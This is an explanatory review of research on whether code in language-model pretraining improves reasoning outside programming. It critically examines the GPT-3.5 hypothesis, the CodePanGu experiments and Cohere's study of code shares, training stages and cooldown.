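# Code in the pretraining of large language models and its effects beyond programming

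## What counts as code in training data, and how its effects are measured

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of documents, which nearly always includes computer code, even when the model isn't intended for programming. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) note in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, a study from the AI company Cohere, that the earlier models PaLM, Gopher and Bloom all had code in their training data although they were not built to write it. Many developers believe that code improves a model's reasoning on subjects unrelated to software. Whether the evidence supports this belief depends a good deal on what researchers count as code, which tasks they use to test reasoning, and which models they compare.

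### The stages of training

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In code a token may be a bracket or part of a variable's name. The model takes in a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand*, a survey of work on code and language models, write the objective for a series of tokens t₁ to tₙ as

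L = Σ log P(tᵢ | tᵢ₋ₖ, …, tᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here Θ is the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and k is the number of earlier tokens the prediction can use. Training changes the parameters to raise this sum, giving a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The formula is the same for code and prose. A good model gives a high probability to "Paris" after "the capital of France is" and to "quantity" after "total = price *".

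Developers decide how much of each kind of document to include in the training data, and the result is called the pretraining mixture. One mixture that Fan, Paparas and colleagues used at Google for *The Magic Correlations* (2026) was 65 percent web pages, 25 percent code and 10 percent reference material such as Wikipedia and scientific papers. The fraction of tokens that come from code is called the code share, and 25 percent is within the usual range for general-purpose models.

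Training then runs through several stages. The Olmo models are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI publishes their data and intermediate versions. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that it covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens for that model. For the preceding generation, pretraining took 90 to 95 percent of the computation used for the base model, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the data as mostly web pages. A base model can continue a text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions.

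Some developers then do continued pretraining, which is more next-token prediction starting from an existing model, often on a different data mixture. Cooldown is a short final phase in which the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) falls and high-quality documents make up more of the data. Aryabumi and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for cooldown, a tenth as many as in the earlier training. Ettinger and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens of code, mathematics and question answering at a similar stage, which they called midtraining.

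Fine-tuning comes next and uses far fewer examples, usually instructions paired with good responses. The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, training the base model took about 47 days and the later stages took about nine.

Code can enter at any of these points, and its effect at one may not last through the next. Fan and colleagues pretrained models on nine data mixtures, fine-tuned them all on the same instructions, and compared their test scores before and after fine-tuning. For models with one billion parameters, the correlation between the two scores was 0.99 on one test of everyday knowledge, −0.43 on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and 0.59 on average over 20 tests. Pretraining results therefore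 help predict how the finished model will perform, but not on every test.

### What researchers file under "code"

Yang and colleagues have the broadest definition: any formal language that a machine can execute and a person can read. That lets in Python and predefined sets of commands, and they stretch it to mathematical formulas, but it leaves out the binary instructions that processors run. People who build training sets have to sort billions of documents and mostly go by source and file type instead. The Cohere study shows how much can end up under the heading:

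- Source files, meaning ordinary programs. Aryabumi and colleagues took 139 billion tokens in 25 programming languages from The Stack, a public collection of code from the hosting site GitHub.
- Markup and data formats such as HTML, CSS, Markdown, YAML and JSON, which describe how a page looks or how data are laid out. These came to 180 billion tokens, more than the programs did. Markdown, a light notation that programmers use mainly for documentation, accounted for 54 percent of the documents.
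- Commits, the records of changes to a program, usually with a note from the programmer.
- Notebooks, which alternate runnable code with explanation and results.
- Question-and-answer threads from StackExchange. Together with the commits and notebooks they made up 21.4 billion tokens of what the study calls code-adjacent data.
- Synthetic problems: 3.2 billion tokens of machine-generated Python exercises that had passed formal verification.

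Other researchers draw the lines elsewhere. Fan and colleagues put StackExchange with Wikipedia, as curated knowledge. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, keep the word "code" for standalone programs and place most documents that mix code with explanation in a category of their own, Code-NL. A short invented document shows what difference this makes:

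A train covers 120 km in two hours, then 60 km in one hour. Its average speed is the total distance divided by the total time.

distance = 120 + 60
hours = 2 + 1
print(distance / hours)
```

In the Cohere study, this text counts as markup, and therefore as code, if it is saved as a Markdown file on GitHub, and as code-adjacent if it is saved as a notebook or posted on StackExchange. If it were on an ordinary web page, it would probably have gone into the study's text corpus, because the researchers removed GitHub and StackExchange from that corpus but not every page with a few lines of Python. Zhao and colleagues would call it Code-NL in nearly all of these cases, because the program sits inside an explanation. They require more than 60 percent of a file to be code after comments and boilerplate are removed, so only the last three lines, on their own in a repository, would be a candidate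 for code in their sense.

The document is also a worked arithmetic problem. If a model gets better at arithmetic after training on many such files, the cause could be the Python, the English, or the combination. An experimenter who removes "code" from the mixture removes all of this material or only part of it, depending on how the data is classified. Source files also mix code and English, since programmers write comments in them. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, left the comments in their code data and suspect that pairing code with a description of what it does may be an important part of any benefit.

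### What the studies call reasoning

In this literature, "reasoning" nearly always means a score on named benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many are multiple-choice tests of common sense. A HellaSwag item gives the start of an everyday scene and four possible continuations. PIQA tests physical know-how, and an item might offer two ways of drying a wet shoe, with newspaper or with ice. Evaluators usually compute the probability the model assigns to each answer and count the highest as its choice, so the model doesn't write out any reasoning.

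Mathematics benchmarks normally require a model to produce a solution and reach the right result. GSM8K contains school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. MATH draws on competitions for secondary-school students, and OlympiadBench on harder, olympiad-level contests. MATH no longer separates the best systems. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 96.2 on it after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. MATH remains hard for the small models that researchers can train many times. Zhao and colleagues' models, trained with and without code, all scored below 50 on a selection of 500 MATH problems.

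Studies group benchmarks differently under labels such as "reasoning." The "natural language reasoning" score in the Cohere study is an average over eleven benchmarks, including HellaSwag, PIQA, and tests of answering yes-or-no questions, answering science exam questions and choosing the end of a story. None of them tests mathematics. Zhao and colleagues report HellaSwag and PIQA as "comprehensive reasoning" and report mathematics separately. The Cohere study counts ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, as reasoning, while Zhao and colleagues count it as general knowledge and Fan and colleagues count it as science. Two papers can therefore reach different conclusions about whether code helps "reasoning" even if their results agree on every test they share.

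A gain on one of these tests gives little reason to expect gains on the rest, because they measure different abilities, such as algebra and knowledge of everyday physical tasks. Even within the commonsense group, Fan and colleagues found that scores moved in different directions as the code share rose from 25 to 45 percent. In their one-billion-parameter models, the correlation between code share and accuracy was −0.77 for PIQA and at least as strongly negative for HellaSwag, but +0.51 for SIQA, a test about social situations, and +0.35 for the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ.

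The negative half of that result is firmer, because with only nine mixtures a correlation must reach about 0.67 in either direction to be significant at the 5 percent level, and the positive correlations do not. It is also hard to attribute the losses to code, because the mixtures with more code also had more reference material (up from 10 to 30 percent) and far less web text (down from 65 to 25 percent). Web pages are a likely source of descriptions of everyday life, so having less web text may have done as much harm as having more code.

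### Three ways of comparing models

In an observational comparison, researchers test existing models that were trained on different amounts of code. This is inexpensive and works even for large models that no university could afford to retrain. But the models differ in more than code, and Petty and colleagues note that companies often disclose neither their data nor their training settings. Even a well-documented pair such as Llama 2 and Code Llama is a poor test, because Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code, so Code Llama had more training overall. Such comparisons can suggest that code matters, but they cannot isolate it as the cause.

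To do that, one has to train models for the purpose and change the data deliberately. In a fixed-budget comparison the total number of tokens stays the same, so every token of code takes the place of a token of something else. In an additive comparison the amount of natural language stays the same and the code comes on top. With m for the code share, Petty and colleagues define the fixed-budget case by

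N_code = m × N_total and N_language = (1 − m) × N_total

and the additive case by

N_total = N_language / (1 − m).

Their starting point was 132 billion tokens of English. The formulas then give these amounts, in billions of tokens:

| Code share | Fixed budget: language + code | Additive: language + code | Additive total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 132 + 0 | 132 + 0 | 132 |
| 25% | 99 + 33 | 132 + 44 | 176 |
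| 50% | 66 + 66 | 132 + 132 | 264 |

The fixed-budget design suits a developer deciding how to spend a set amount of computation. It measures the effect of replacing other data with code, so the result depends on what is replaced. Replacing dull web pages is a different experiment from replacing mathematics textbooks. At very high code shares, the model may also have seen too little English to understand the test questions.

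The additive design keeps the amount of English constant, but the model with more code has also had more training. Petty and colleagues therefore trained extra models on the larger totals using only natural language. This allows a model trained on 132 billion tokens each of code and English to be compared with one trained on 264 billion tokens of English, which is a fixed-budget comparison at a higher budget. The additive comparison tests whether adding code helps at all, while the fixed-budget one tests whether it helps more than adding the same amount of prose.

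Effect sizes also need careful reading, because many papers report relative change. In the Cohere study, the model without code averaged 49.0 on the eleven reasoning benchmarks. A model trained first on half code and half text, then on mostly text, averaged 53.0. The gain is 4 percentage points, or about 8 percent relative to 49.0, which Aryabumi and colleagues give as 8.2 percent. Measured relative to 53.0, the same gap is a loss of 7.5 percent.

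Relative change can make small differences look large when the starting score is low. The same two models scored 9.5 and 9.9 on questions of world knowledge, a relative improvement of 4.2 percent. That is about half the relative improvement on reasoning, but the absolute gain of 0.4 points is only a tenth of the gain on reasoning. A score of 49 on a set of multiple-choice tests is also less impressive than it sounds, because guessing scores about 25 on HellaSwag, which has four options per question, and about 50 on PIQA, which has two.

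### Why code might help, and why it might hurt

Researchers had reasons to expect a benefit from training on code before they ran any controlled experiments. Programs obey a strict syntax, in which every open bracket must close, perhaps many lines later. They set out procedures in explicit, ordered steps. They also reuse names, so predicting the next token often requires keeping track of what a variable stands for. Petty and colleagues add that code tends to be of good quality, because programmers have tools that catch mistakes, and that its meaning is grounded in what the program does. Yang and colleagues emphasize this last property, noting that one can run and check each step.

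The argument that models benefit from code because its meaning can be checked is weaker for pretraining than it looks, because next-token prediction never runs the program. The model can benefit from that meaning only through the text, for instance because working programs are more consistent than most prose, or because a comment or a notebook records the output. In reinforcement learning, a computer can run the model's code and reward the model when the code passes a test.

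The main argument against code is that it displaces other text. A repository of payment software contains little about how ice melts, what people do at weddings or who governed France in 1800, and under a fixed training budget, including it means leaving out some pages that cover such things. Fan and colleagues suggest that the lack of physical description in code is a reason for the drops in HellaSwag and PIQA scores. If so, the harm should be greatest when code replaces prose, and should shrink or vanish when code is added without removing prose. If scores fall even when all the prose is kept, missing prose cannot be the whole explanation.

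## Where the claim came from: GPT-3.5 and CodePanGu

The belief that models learn to reason from code took hold between 2021 and 2023, largely because people outside OpenAI were trying to work out why some of its models were much better than others. OpenAI disclosed little about how it had trained them, so the early evidence was mostly observational.

### Codex and its successors

In July 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a family of models for writing Python. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters and trained them for another 100 billion tokens on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub. At that scale this is continued pretraining, though they call it fine-tuning. Given one attempt per problem, the largest Codex model solved 28.8 percent of the 164 hand-written programming problems in HumanEval,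 while GPT-3 solved none.

The Codex paper measured only programming ability, so it gives no evidence that code improved the models in other ways. It did test transfer in the opposite direction, from English to code. Chen and colleagues expected a model already trained on English to end up better at code than one trained from scratch. It learned faster but ended up no better, which they thought might be because the code dataset was so large.

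OpenAI reused the Codex name for a much stronger model, code-davinci-002, which outsiders could try from about mid-2022. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models from many developers, reports that code-davinci-002 was consistently the most accurate on reasoning tests, including some written entirely in ordinary language. On a synthetic test with abstract symbols, it scored 55.0 percent. A related general-purpose model, text-davinci-002, scored 47.3 percent, and no other model scored above 40.

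### The argument from GPT-3.5

*How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, an online essay by Fu, Peng and Khot (December 2022), tried to trace the abilities of these models, known together as GPT-3.5, to stages of their training. The ability they found most interesting was chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) had shown that by using this method, with eight worked examples in the prompt, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM could set a record on the GSM8K word problems.

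The case for code as the source of this ability goes roughly as follows:

1. The original GPT-3 of 2020 had no training on code and could not do chain-of-thought reasoning.
2. OpenAI then tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions. The result, text-davinci-001, was still poor at it, so instruction tuning is probably not the source.
3. Both code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 had training on code, and both could do it.
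4. So could PaLM, with about 5 percent code in its data, and GitHub's assistant Copilot, which supposedly ran on a model of only 12 billion parameters.
5. Instruction data is too scarce to teach a new ability (OpenAI had reported 77,000 examples), but code is not. The Codex files came to about 28 percent of the size of GPT-3's training data.

That left code as "the number one suspect". Fu and colleagues added the intuition that writing a procedure resembles solving a problem step by step. They also said they had only correlations and "no hard evidence", and called the idea a hypothesis they tended to believe.

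However, much besides code changed between GPT-3 and code-davinci-002. Fu and colleagues themselves thought it highly likely that OpenAI had started from a different base model, and they suspected that the newer model had also been instruction-tuned. Its training data ran to 2021 instead of 2019, it could take in at least twice as much text at once, and it may have been larger. Any of these changes could have improved its reasoning. The weakness of text-davinci-001 suggests that instruction tuning alone was not enough, but the improvement could still have come from code, newer data, a better base model or a combination of changes.

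The claim that GPT-3 was trained on no code is also too strong. Chen and colleagues say they began work on Codex after noticing that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs from a description, although OpenAI had not set out to teach it that. Some code must have been in the web pages it was trained on. The comparison is therefore between a little code and a lot, and nobody outside OpenAI knew how much code was in the data for code-davinci-002, since the figure of 28 percent describes the 2021 Codex data.

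PaLM is weak support too, because it had three times as many parameters as GPT-3, and Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought reasoning appears in sufficiently large models. Copilot would be better evidence, because size alone could not explain chain-of-thought reasoning in a 12-billion-parameter model. But the essay gives no scores for Copilot, and the 12-billion figure was a supposition.

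Fu and colleagues suggested a better test, which was to compare an early Codex model of 12 billion parameters with two Google models of 11 billion, T5 and its instruction-tuned version FlanT5. The three were similar in size and trained on similar web text, and differed mainly in whether they had extra training on code, on instructions or on neither. No one had made the comparison when the essay was written.

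### Commonsense tasks written as Python

Two months earlier, Madaan, Zhou and colleagues (2022) had published what looked like more direct evidence in *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners*. Their tasks were unrelated to software but required structured answers. In one, a model had to break an everyday goal into steps and identify which steps depend on others. In another, it had to track where things are during a process, such as water moving from soil to roots to leaf in photosynthesis. In a third, it had to produce a graph showing how an argument supports or counters a belief.

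Earlier methods had models write such graphs as flat lists of connections, a format that is rare in ordinary text. Madaan and colleagues turned each graph into a Python class instead. For the goal of posting a letter, it might look like this:

```
class Tree:
    goal = "post a letter"
    def __init__(self):
        # nodes
        buy_stamp = Node()
        stick_on_stamp = Node()
        drop_in_postbox = Node()
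        # edges
        buy_stamp.children = [stick_on_stamp]
        stick_on_stamp.children = [drop_in_postbox]
```

The prompt contained a few complete classes, between 3 and 30 depending on the task, followed by an unfinished one that gave only the new goal. The model, code-davinci-002, completed the class, and the researchers converted it back into a graph for scoring. They used Python only as notation and did not run the program to get the answer.

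On the argument graphs, 45.2 percent of the outputs from Codex (code-davinci-002) were structurally valid, compared with 23.6 percent for text-davinci-002 with the graphs written as text. A smaller model, T5-large, reached 38.2 percent after fine-tuning on 1,500 examples, fifty times as many as Codex had in its prompt. On the tracking task, Codex scored 63.0 and text-davinci-002 scored 58.0. But when the models had to produce a whole plan from a goal, text-davinci-002 matched the shape of the reference graph more often.

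Madaan and colleagues also tried each model with each format. These are the percentages of predicted links between steps that were correct, when the models received the steps and only had to connect them:

| Model | Graph as text | Graph as Python |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 43.1 | 50.6 |
| code-davinci-002 | 45.3 | 57.3 |

With text prompts the two models are about 2 points apart. Switching to Python adds 7.6 points for one and 12 for the other, so on this task the notation mattered more than the choice of model. On the argument graphs, only code-davinci-002 produced more valid structures in Python; text-davinci-002 stayed at 33 percent. (That is well above the 23.6 in the main comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

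The bigger problem is the baseline, text-davinci-002, which Madaan and colleagues treated as a model of natural language. According to *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) and Fu and colleagues, OpenAI had made it by instruction-tuning code-davinci-002, the code model it was compared with. If so, both models had the same training on code. Fu and colleagues also thought that instruction tuning had made text-davinci-002 better at answering without examples but worse at learning from examples in the prompt. That could explain why it did worse, since all of Madaan and colleagues' tests relied on such examples.

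The same flaw affects *The Magic of IF* (2023), a follow-up on causal reasoning. In a task about changing an event in a story while keeping as much of the ending as possible, Codex scored 74.3 for overlap with the reference answers and text-davinci-002 scored 53.5. The study also tested CodeGen and StarCoder, two openly available code models. They followed the format, but most of their output contradicted the story, so extensive training on code was evidently not enough by itself.

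The finding about notation has held up better. *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs* (2024) compares code and text versions of the same questions on three models and five datasets. The code version scored higher in 11 of the 15 model-dataset pairs, with an average gain of 8.5 points, about twice the average loss in the other four. This is useful for writing prompts, but because all three models were trained on code, it cannot show whether a model trained without code would reason less well.

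### CodePanGu

By 2023 the hypothesis was being repeated as an established finding. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023) cites Fu and colleagues among researchers who had "verified" that models trained on code reason well, and concludes that code is essential. Ma, Yu and colleagues then trained a model to find out when code helps, in one of the first experiments on the question.

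Ma and colleagues' baselines were the 2.6- and 13-billion-parameter versions of PanGu-α, a family of Chinese language models that Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) had trained on text. Ma and colleagues then trained CodePanGu, a 2.6-billion-parameter model, from scratch on about 100 gigabytes of text, collected the same way as PanGu-α's, and about 50 gigabytes of Python. Most of the tests were multiple-choice.

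| Test | PanGu 2.6B | PanGu 13B | CodePanGu 2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (Chinese exam questions) | 36.4 | 45.5 | 40.9 |
| JEC-QA (China's judicial exam) | 27.0 | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| ScienceQA (science questions) | 45.9 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| E-KAR (analogies from a civil service exam) | 32.2 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| CosQA (does this code answer the query?) | 47.0 | 46.9 | 50.5 |
| MBPP (writing short Python programs) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 |

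CodePanGu beat the text model of the same size on all six tests and the much larger text model on five. Ma and colleagues concluded that including code in pretraining significantly improves general reasoning, and that it may help a developer on a tight budget more than a bigger model would.

The margins are too small to support so much confidence. The gain on science questions is 0.1 points. Every logic score in the paper is a multiple of 1/22, which suggests that the test had 22 questions and CodePanGu led by one. The largest gain in general reasoning, on analogies, fits a test of 335 questions of which CodePanGu got 121 right and PanGu 108, and two equally good models could easily differ by that much. Random guessing would score 50 on CosQA, and none of the models clearly did better. PanGu also gained nothing on law, science or CosQA from having five times as many parameters, and tests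 whose scores barely change with such a large increase in size are poor ways to detect the effect of code.

Ma and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought reasoning, the ability that had prompted the discussion. With reasoning steps included in the input, CodePanGu scored 70.3 on science questions and 72.8 on analogies, compared with 68.8 and 69.6 for PanGu, the text model. But the models only had to use the steps they were given rather than produce their own, and on analogies PanGu improved slightly more than CodePanGu. These results fall short of showing that code teaches a model to work through a problem.

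Petty and colleagues object that the comparison does not isolate the effect of code. CodePanGu's training set held about 42 billion tokens, nearly 60 percent more than the roughly 26.5 billion in the set used for both PanGu models. Ma and colleagues trained no model on an equally large amount of text, so this is an additive comparison without the text-only control. The extra data could matter a good deal. Zeng and colleagues describe the PanGu models as under-trained and report that they were still improving when training stopped, so more text might have raised their scores too.

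Petty and colleagues also point out that the models were built differently. PanGu 2.6B has 40 attention heads, the components that relate each token to earlier ones, and CodePanGu has 32. The models also used different settings for the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. CodePanGu has a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens and PanGu has about 40,000, so the two token counts are not exactly comparable. Any of these differences might be harmless, but the gains are so small that even a minor difference could account for them.

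The objection is weaker against the second half of the study, which covers instruction tuning. Ma and colleagues tuned the same PanGu model once on text instructions and once on a mixture that included 150,000 code-related examples. At 2.6 billion parameters, the mixture raised the law score by 0.9 points and the logic score by what was probably one question, but lowered science by 1.0 points and analogies by 1.8. At 13 billion, the logic score did not change and the other three rose by 0.5 to 1.9 points. Coding scores rose at both sizes. Ma and colleagues inferred that code instructions mainly help with coding, and that developers who want better general reasoning should add code in pretraining.

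Their own results cast doubt on the second part of that advice. After tuning on the mixture, CodePanGu scored 27.2 on analogies and 41.9 on science, below the 28.7 and 43.4 of the PanGu model that had been trained on code only during tuning. Its 3.9-point lead on analogies had become a 1.5-point deficit. The order of the examples may be part of the reason, since these CodePanGu scores come from a schedule that began with half code and reduced the share in steps. With a constant mixture, CodePanGu did about as well as PanGu on both tests but still no better on analogies, so any gain there from code in pretraining did not last through tuning.

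DuReader, one of four further tests, asks a model to find the answer to a question in a passage. The score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 15.3 to 8.7 with code in pretraining, and from 34.9 to 25.1 with code in instruction tuning. On the other three tests the changes were under two points, and Ma and colleagues say that code did almost no harm to other abilities. The pretraining drop has the same confounds as the gains, although a larger training set would normally be expected to raise the score. The instruction-tuning drop is harder to dismiss, because both versions started from the same model.

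The findings that still hold after the criticism are mostly about programming, where code helped at both stages. Even for programming, the MBPP evidence is weak, because the scores measure how closely a program's wording matches a reference solution, and Chen and colleagues had found that wrong programs often match as well as right ones. On general reasoning, CodePanGu's results could reflect a small benefit from code, a small benefit from more data, or chance. Distinguishing these explanations required models that differed only in their data, which the Cohere team and Petty and colleagues later trained.

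## Cohere's 64 training runs: code at different stages and shares

Aryabumi and colleagues posted *To Code, or Not to Code?* in August 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They pretrained 64 models with either 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters, varying how much code the models trained on, what kind it was, and when in training it came. All the models used the same vocabulary, optimiser and type of architecture, so they don't have the differences in construction that made the CodePanGu results hard to interpret.

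The text came from SlimPajama, a cleaned public collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and Wikipedia. Without its GitHub and StackExchange documents, it held 503 billion tokens, enough for the longest runs without repeating any text. Most of the code was source files from The Stack, but some runs also included markup. Zhao and colleagues later criticised counting markup as code because it contains much ordinary knowledge.

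Each model received a knowledge score and a programming score in addition to its average over eleven reasoning benchmarks. The knowledge score averages results on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which ask factual questions without offering answer choices. The programming score is the percentage of HumanEval and MBPP problems that the model solved on the first attempt. The researchers also had Command-R+, another Cohere model, compare pairs of answers to 200 open-ended prompts. They did not study effects on safety or bias.

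### Four ways to spend 400 billion tokens

The central experiment compares four recipes at 470 million parameters, all with the same budget:

- Text-only: 400 billion tokens of text.
- Balanced-only: equal parts text and code from start to finish.
- Balanced-then-text: 200 billion tokens in equal parts, then 200 billion that are nine-tenths text and one-tenth code.
- Code-then-text: 200 billion tokens of code, a fifth of it markup, then the same text-heavy mixture.

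Aryabumi and colleagues kept 10 percent code in the text-heavy half so that the data would not change too abruptly. Balanced-then-text contains 100 billion tokens of code in its first half and 20 billion in its second, so code makes up 30 percent of the whole run.

| Recipe | Text + code (billions) | Code share | Reasoning | Knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 400 + 0 | 0% | 49.0 | 9.5 | 0.4 |
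| Balanced-only | 200 + 200 | 50% | 51.8 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| Balanced-then-text | 280 + 120 | 30% | 53.0 | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Code-then-text | 180 + 220 | 55% | 53.3 | 9.5 | 4.1 |

The abstract's headline figures compare the balanced-then-text model with the text-only model. The balanced-then-text model scored 8.2 percent higher on reasoning and 4.2 percent higher on knowledge, in relative terms. The "12x boost" in programming was a rise from 0.4 to 4.8, which means the text-only model could barely program and the balanced-then-text model still failed on about 95 percent of problems.

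The code-then-text result is more surprising. That model trained on less than half as much text as the text-only model, yet it had the same knowledge score and did 4.3 points better on reasoning. It should have done badly if code's main effect were to displace useful prose.

The order of the data clearly mattered too. The code-then-text model had nearly the same share of code as the balanced-only model, but scored 1.5 points higher on reasoning and 1.4 higher on knowledge. Finishing on text hurt its programming, however. Its programming score was 15.5 after the first 200 billion tokens, which were all code, and 4.1 after the text-heavy half that followed.

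The design lacks a control that trains on text in both stages. The two recipes that end on text train in two stages, and a second stage often starts a new learning-rate schedule. A text-then-text recipe with the same break between stages would have shown whether the break itself affected the results.

### Code shares from 0 to 100 percent

In a separate test that varied only the share of code, the researchers trained six 470-million-parameter models from scratch on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. Reasoning was best at 25 percent code, 3.4 percent above the text-only model. It held up as far as 75 percent and then fell quickly, to 18.3 percent below the text-only model at 100 percent.

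Scores on knowledge tasks fell with each increase in the share of code. Compared with the model trained without code, they were 3.4 percent lower at 25 percent code, 31 percent lower at 75 percent and 86 percent lower with code alone. Programming scores rose roughly linearly, and the all-code model scored 2.6 times as high as the one with 25 percent code.

In the preprint, Aryabumi and colleagues call 25 percent the optimal share of code for the average of reasoning and knowledge. But 25 percent was the smallest non-zero share they tried, so the real optimum could be 10 percent or 35 percent. The result also depends on averaging the raw scores. Reasoning scores are about five times as high as knowledge scores, so a 3.4 percent gain in reasoning far outweighs a 3.4 percent loss in knowledge. A developer who cared only about factual knowledge would have reason to leave code out, based on the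 same six models.

The reasoning gain here is less than half the headline 8.2 percent, although the code shares (25 and 30 percent) are close. Part of the difference comes from finishing on text. The balanced-then-text model scored 52.0 on reasoning halfway through its training, and the text-heavy second half raised that to 53.0. This added only one of the four points in the headline gain, as the model had already gained the other three by the halfway mark.

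Most of the remaining difference seems to lie in the baseline. The headline compares code with a text-only model trained on 400 billion tokens, and the share test compares it with one trained on 200 billion. The text does not state the second model's score, but one can estimate it, because the halfway models from the recipes match the share test's 50 and 100 percent models in size and token count:

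- The equal-parts model scored 52.0. No share beat text-only by more than 3.4 percent, so text-only should have scored at least 52.0 / 1.034 = 50.3.
- The code-only model scored 44.7. If that is 18.3 percent below text-only, then text-only scored 44.7 / 0.817 = 54.7.

These estimates disagree, so the two experiments must differ somewhere, perhaps in the exact code used or in the benchmarks averaged. But both estimates are higher than 49.0, the score of the text-only model that trained for twice as long on the same corpus, and more text should not make a model worse at these tests. If 49.0 is low by chance, every gain measured from it is inflated. The headline figure would be 5.4 percent against a baseline of 50.3, and there would be no gain against 54.7.

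Training the text-only model a second time would have done much to settle this. By the paper's figures, it would have taken about 9,500 chip-hours, less than the 13,800 for one 200-billion-token run of the larger model.

### Better code, and documents close to code

Aryabumi and colleagues also asked whether the kind of code matters. They first trained a model on only ordinary source files, 200 billion tokens in total, then replaced some of the code with other material while keeping the total the same.

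| Replacement | Share of tokens | Change in reasoning | Change in programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Python problems | 10% | +9% | +44.9% |
| GitHub issues, StackExchange and notebooks | 15% | +6.3% | −9.4% |
| Markup | 20% | +2.8% | −15.7% |

The synthetic problems had the largest effect despite making up the smallest share. They were the only addition that improved programming, which is unsurprising since the problems and both programming tests are in Python. The dataset held 3.2 billion tokens, so filling a tenth of the run took about six passes through it.

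It is harder to tell whether code quality caused this. The starting model had been trained on almost no English beyond comments and names, and was then tested in English. Discussion threads and documentation files would help such a model simply because they are prose. The synthetic problems might also help for this reason if they come with written task descriptions, but the dataset is proprietary, so nobody outside Cohere can check. None of these models reasoned well, either. The code-only starting point for code-then-text, whose training data was one-fifth markup, scored 44.7. That implies a score of about 47 for the version with synthetic problems, still below even the doubtful text-only baseline.

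The effect was smaller once there was plenty of text. Adding synthetic problems to the balanced-then-text recipe improved reasoning by 2 percent, or about one point. The programming gain was large, at 35 percent according to the results section or 41 percent according to the introduction. A one-point gain in reasoning from a single run is weak support for the abstract's statement that code quality has "an outsized impact across all tasks".

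### Cooldown, and how much the early code was worth

The 40-billion-token cooldown used selected text, mathematics, instructions and code, with code making up 20 percent. For balanced-then-text, Cohere also ran a version of the cooldown without code.

A cooldown with code improved the model by 3.6 percent on reasoning, 10.1 percent on knowledge and about 20 percent on programming. Without code, reasoning and programming did not improve and knowledge rose by 3.1 percent. In scores, reasoning ended at about 52.9 without code and 54.9 with it. This is among the paper's cleanest results because both versions started from the same model and were trained on the same number of further tokens.

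The summary figures leave out what the cooldown did to the other recipes:

| Recipe | Reasoning: before → after | Knowledge: before → after | Programming: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 49.0 → 54.1 | 9.5 → 11.1 | 0.4 → 4.4 |
| Balanced-only | 51.8 → 53.2 | 8.1 → 11.1 | 9.0 → 8.4 |
| Balanced-then-text | 53.0 → 54.9 | 9.9 → 10.9 | 4.8 → 5.8 |
| Code-then-text | 53.3 → 52.1 | 9.5 → 10.3 | 4.1 → 7.5 |

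The text-only model gained 5.1 points on reasoning, and its deficit against balanced-then-text fell from 4.0 points to 0.8. On knowledge it moved from slightly behind to slightly ahead, and the twelvefold gap in programming became a gap of about a third. It also overtook two of the three recipes with early code, balanced-only and code-then-text, on reasoning.

At that point the text-only model had trained on 8 billion tokens of code out of 440 billion, under 2 percent. Balanced-then-text had trained on 128 billion, or 29 percent. On these tests, the extra 120 billion tokens of code added 0.8 points on reasoning and 1.4 on programming, with no gain on knowledge. For a developer who plans to include code in cooldown anyway, these gains are a much weaker argument than the abstract's 8.2 percent for also including it earlier.

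The results are consistent with the idea that a little code at the end is all a model needs, but they don't establish it. Removing code from the balanced-then-text cooldown removed the reasoning gain, but that model had already trained on a lot of code. The text-only model may have needed something else that the cooldown supplied, such as mathematics or practice with questions and answers. It may also have recovered from a poor baseline, as the share test suggests.

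A text-only model with a code-free cooldown would separate these explanations. Aryabumi and colleagues apparently trained one, since they write in an appendix on the GSM8K word problems that code at any stage improved on a model trained without any code, even in cooldown. They don't give that model's reasoning or knowledge score. The GSM8K results are very low. Code in cooldown raised the best model's score from 2.9 to 4.12 percent, about 16 more correct answers out of 1,319.

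The paper recommends including code in every phase, with a balanced mixture at the start, less code later, and some in cooldown. The balanced-then-text model scores highest after cooldown, but its average across reasoning and knowledge is only slightly above the text-only model's, at 32.9 to 32.6. The recommendation for cooldown is better supported than the one for the start.

### How much could be chance

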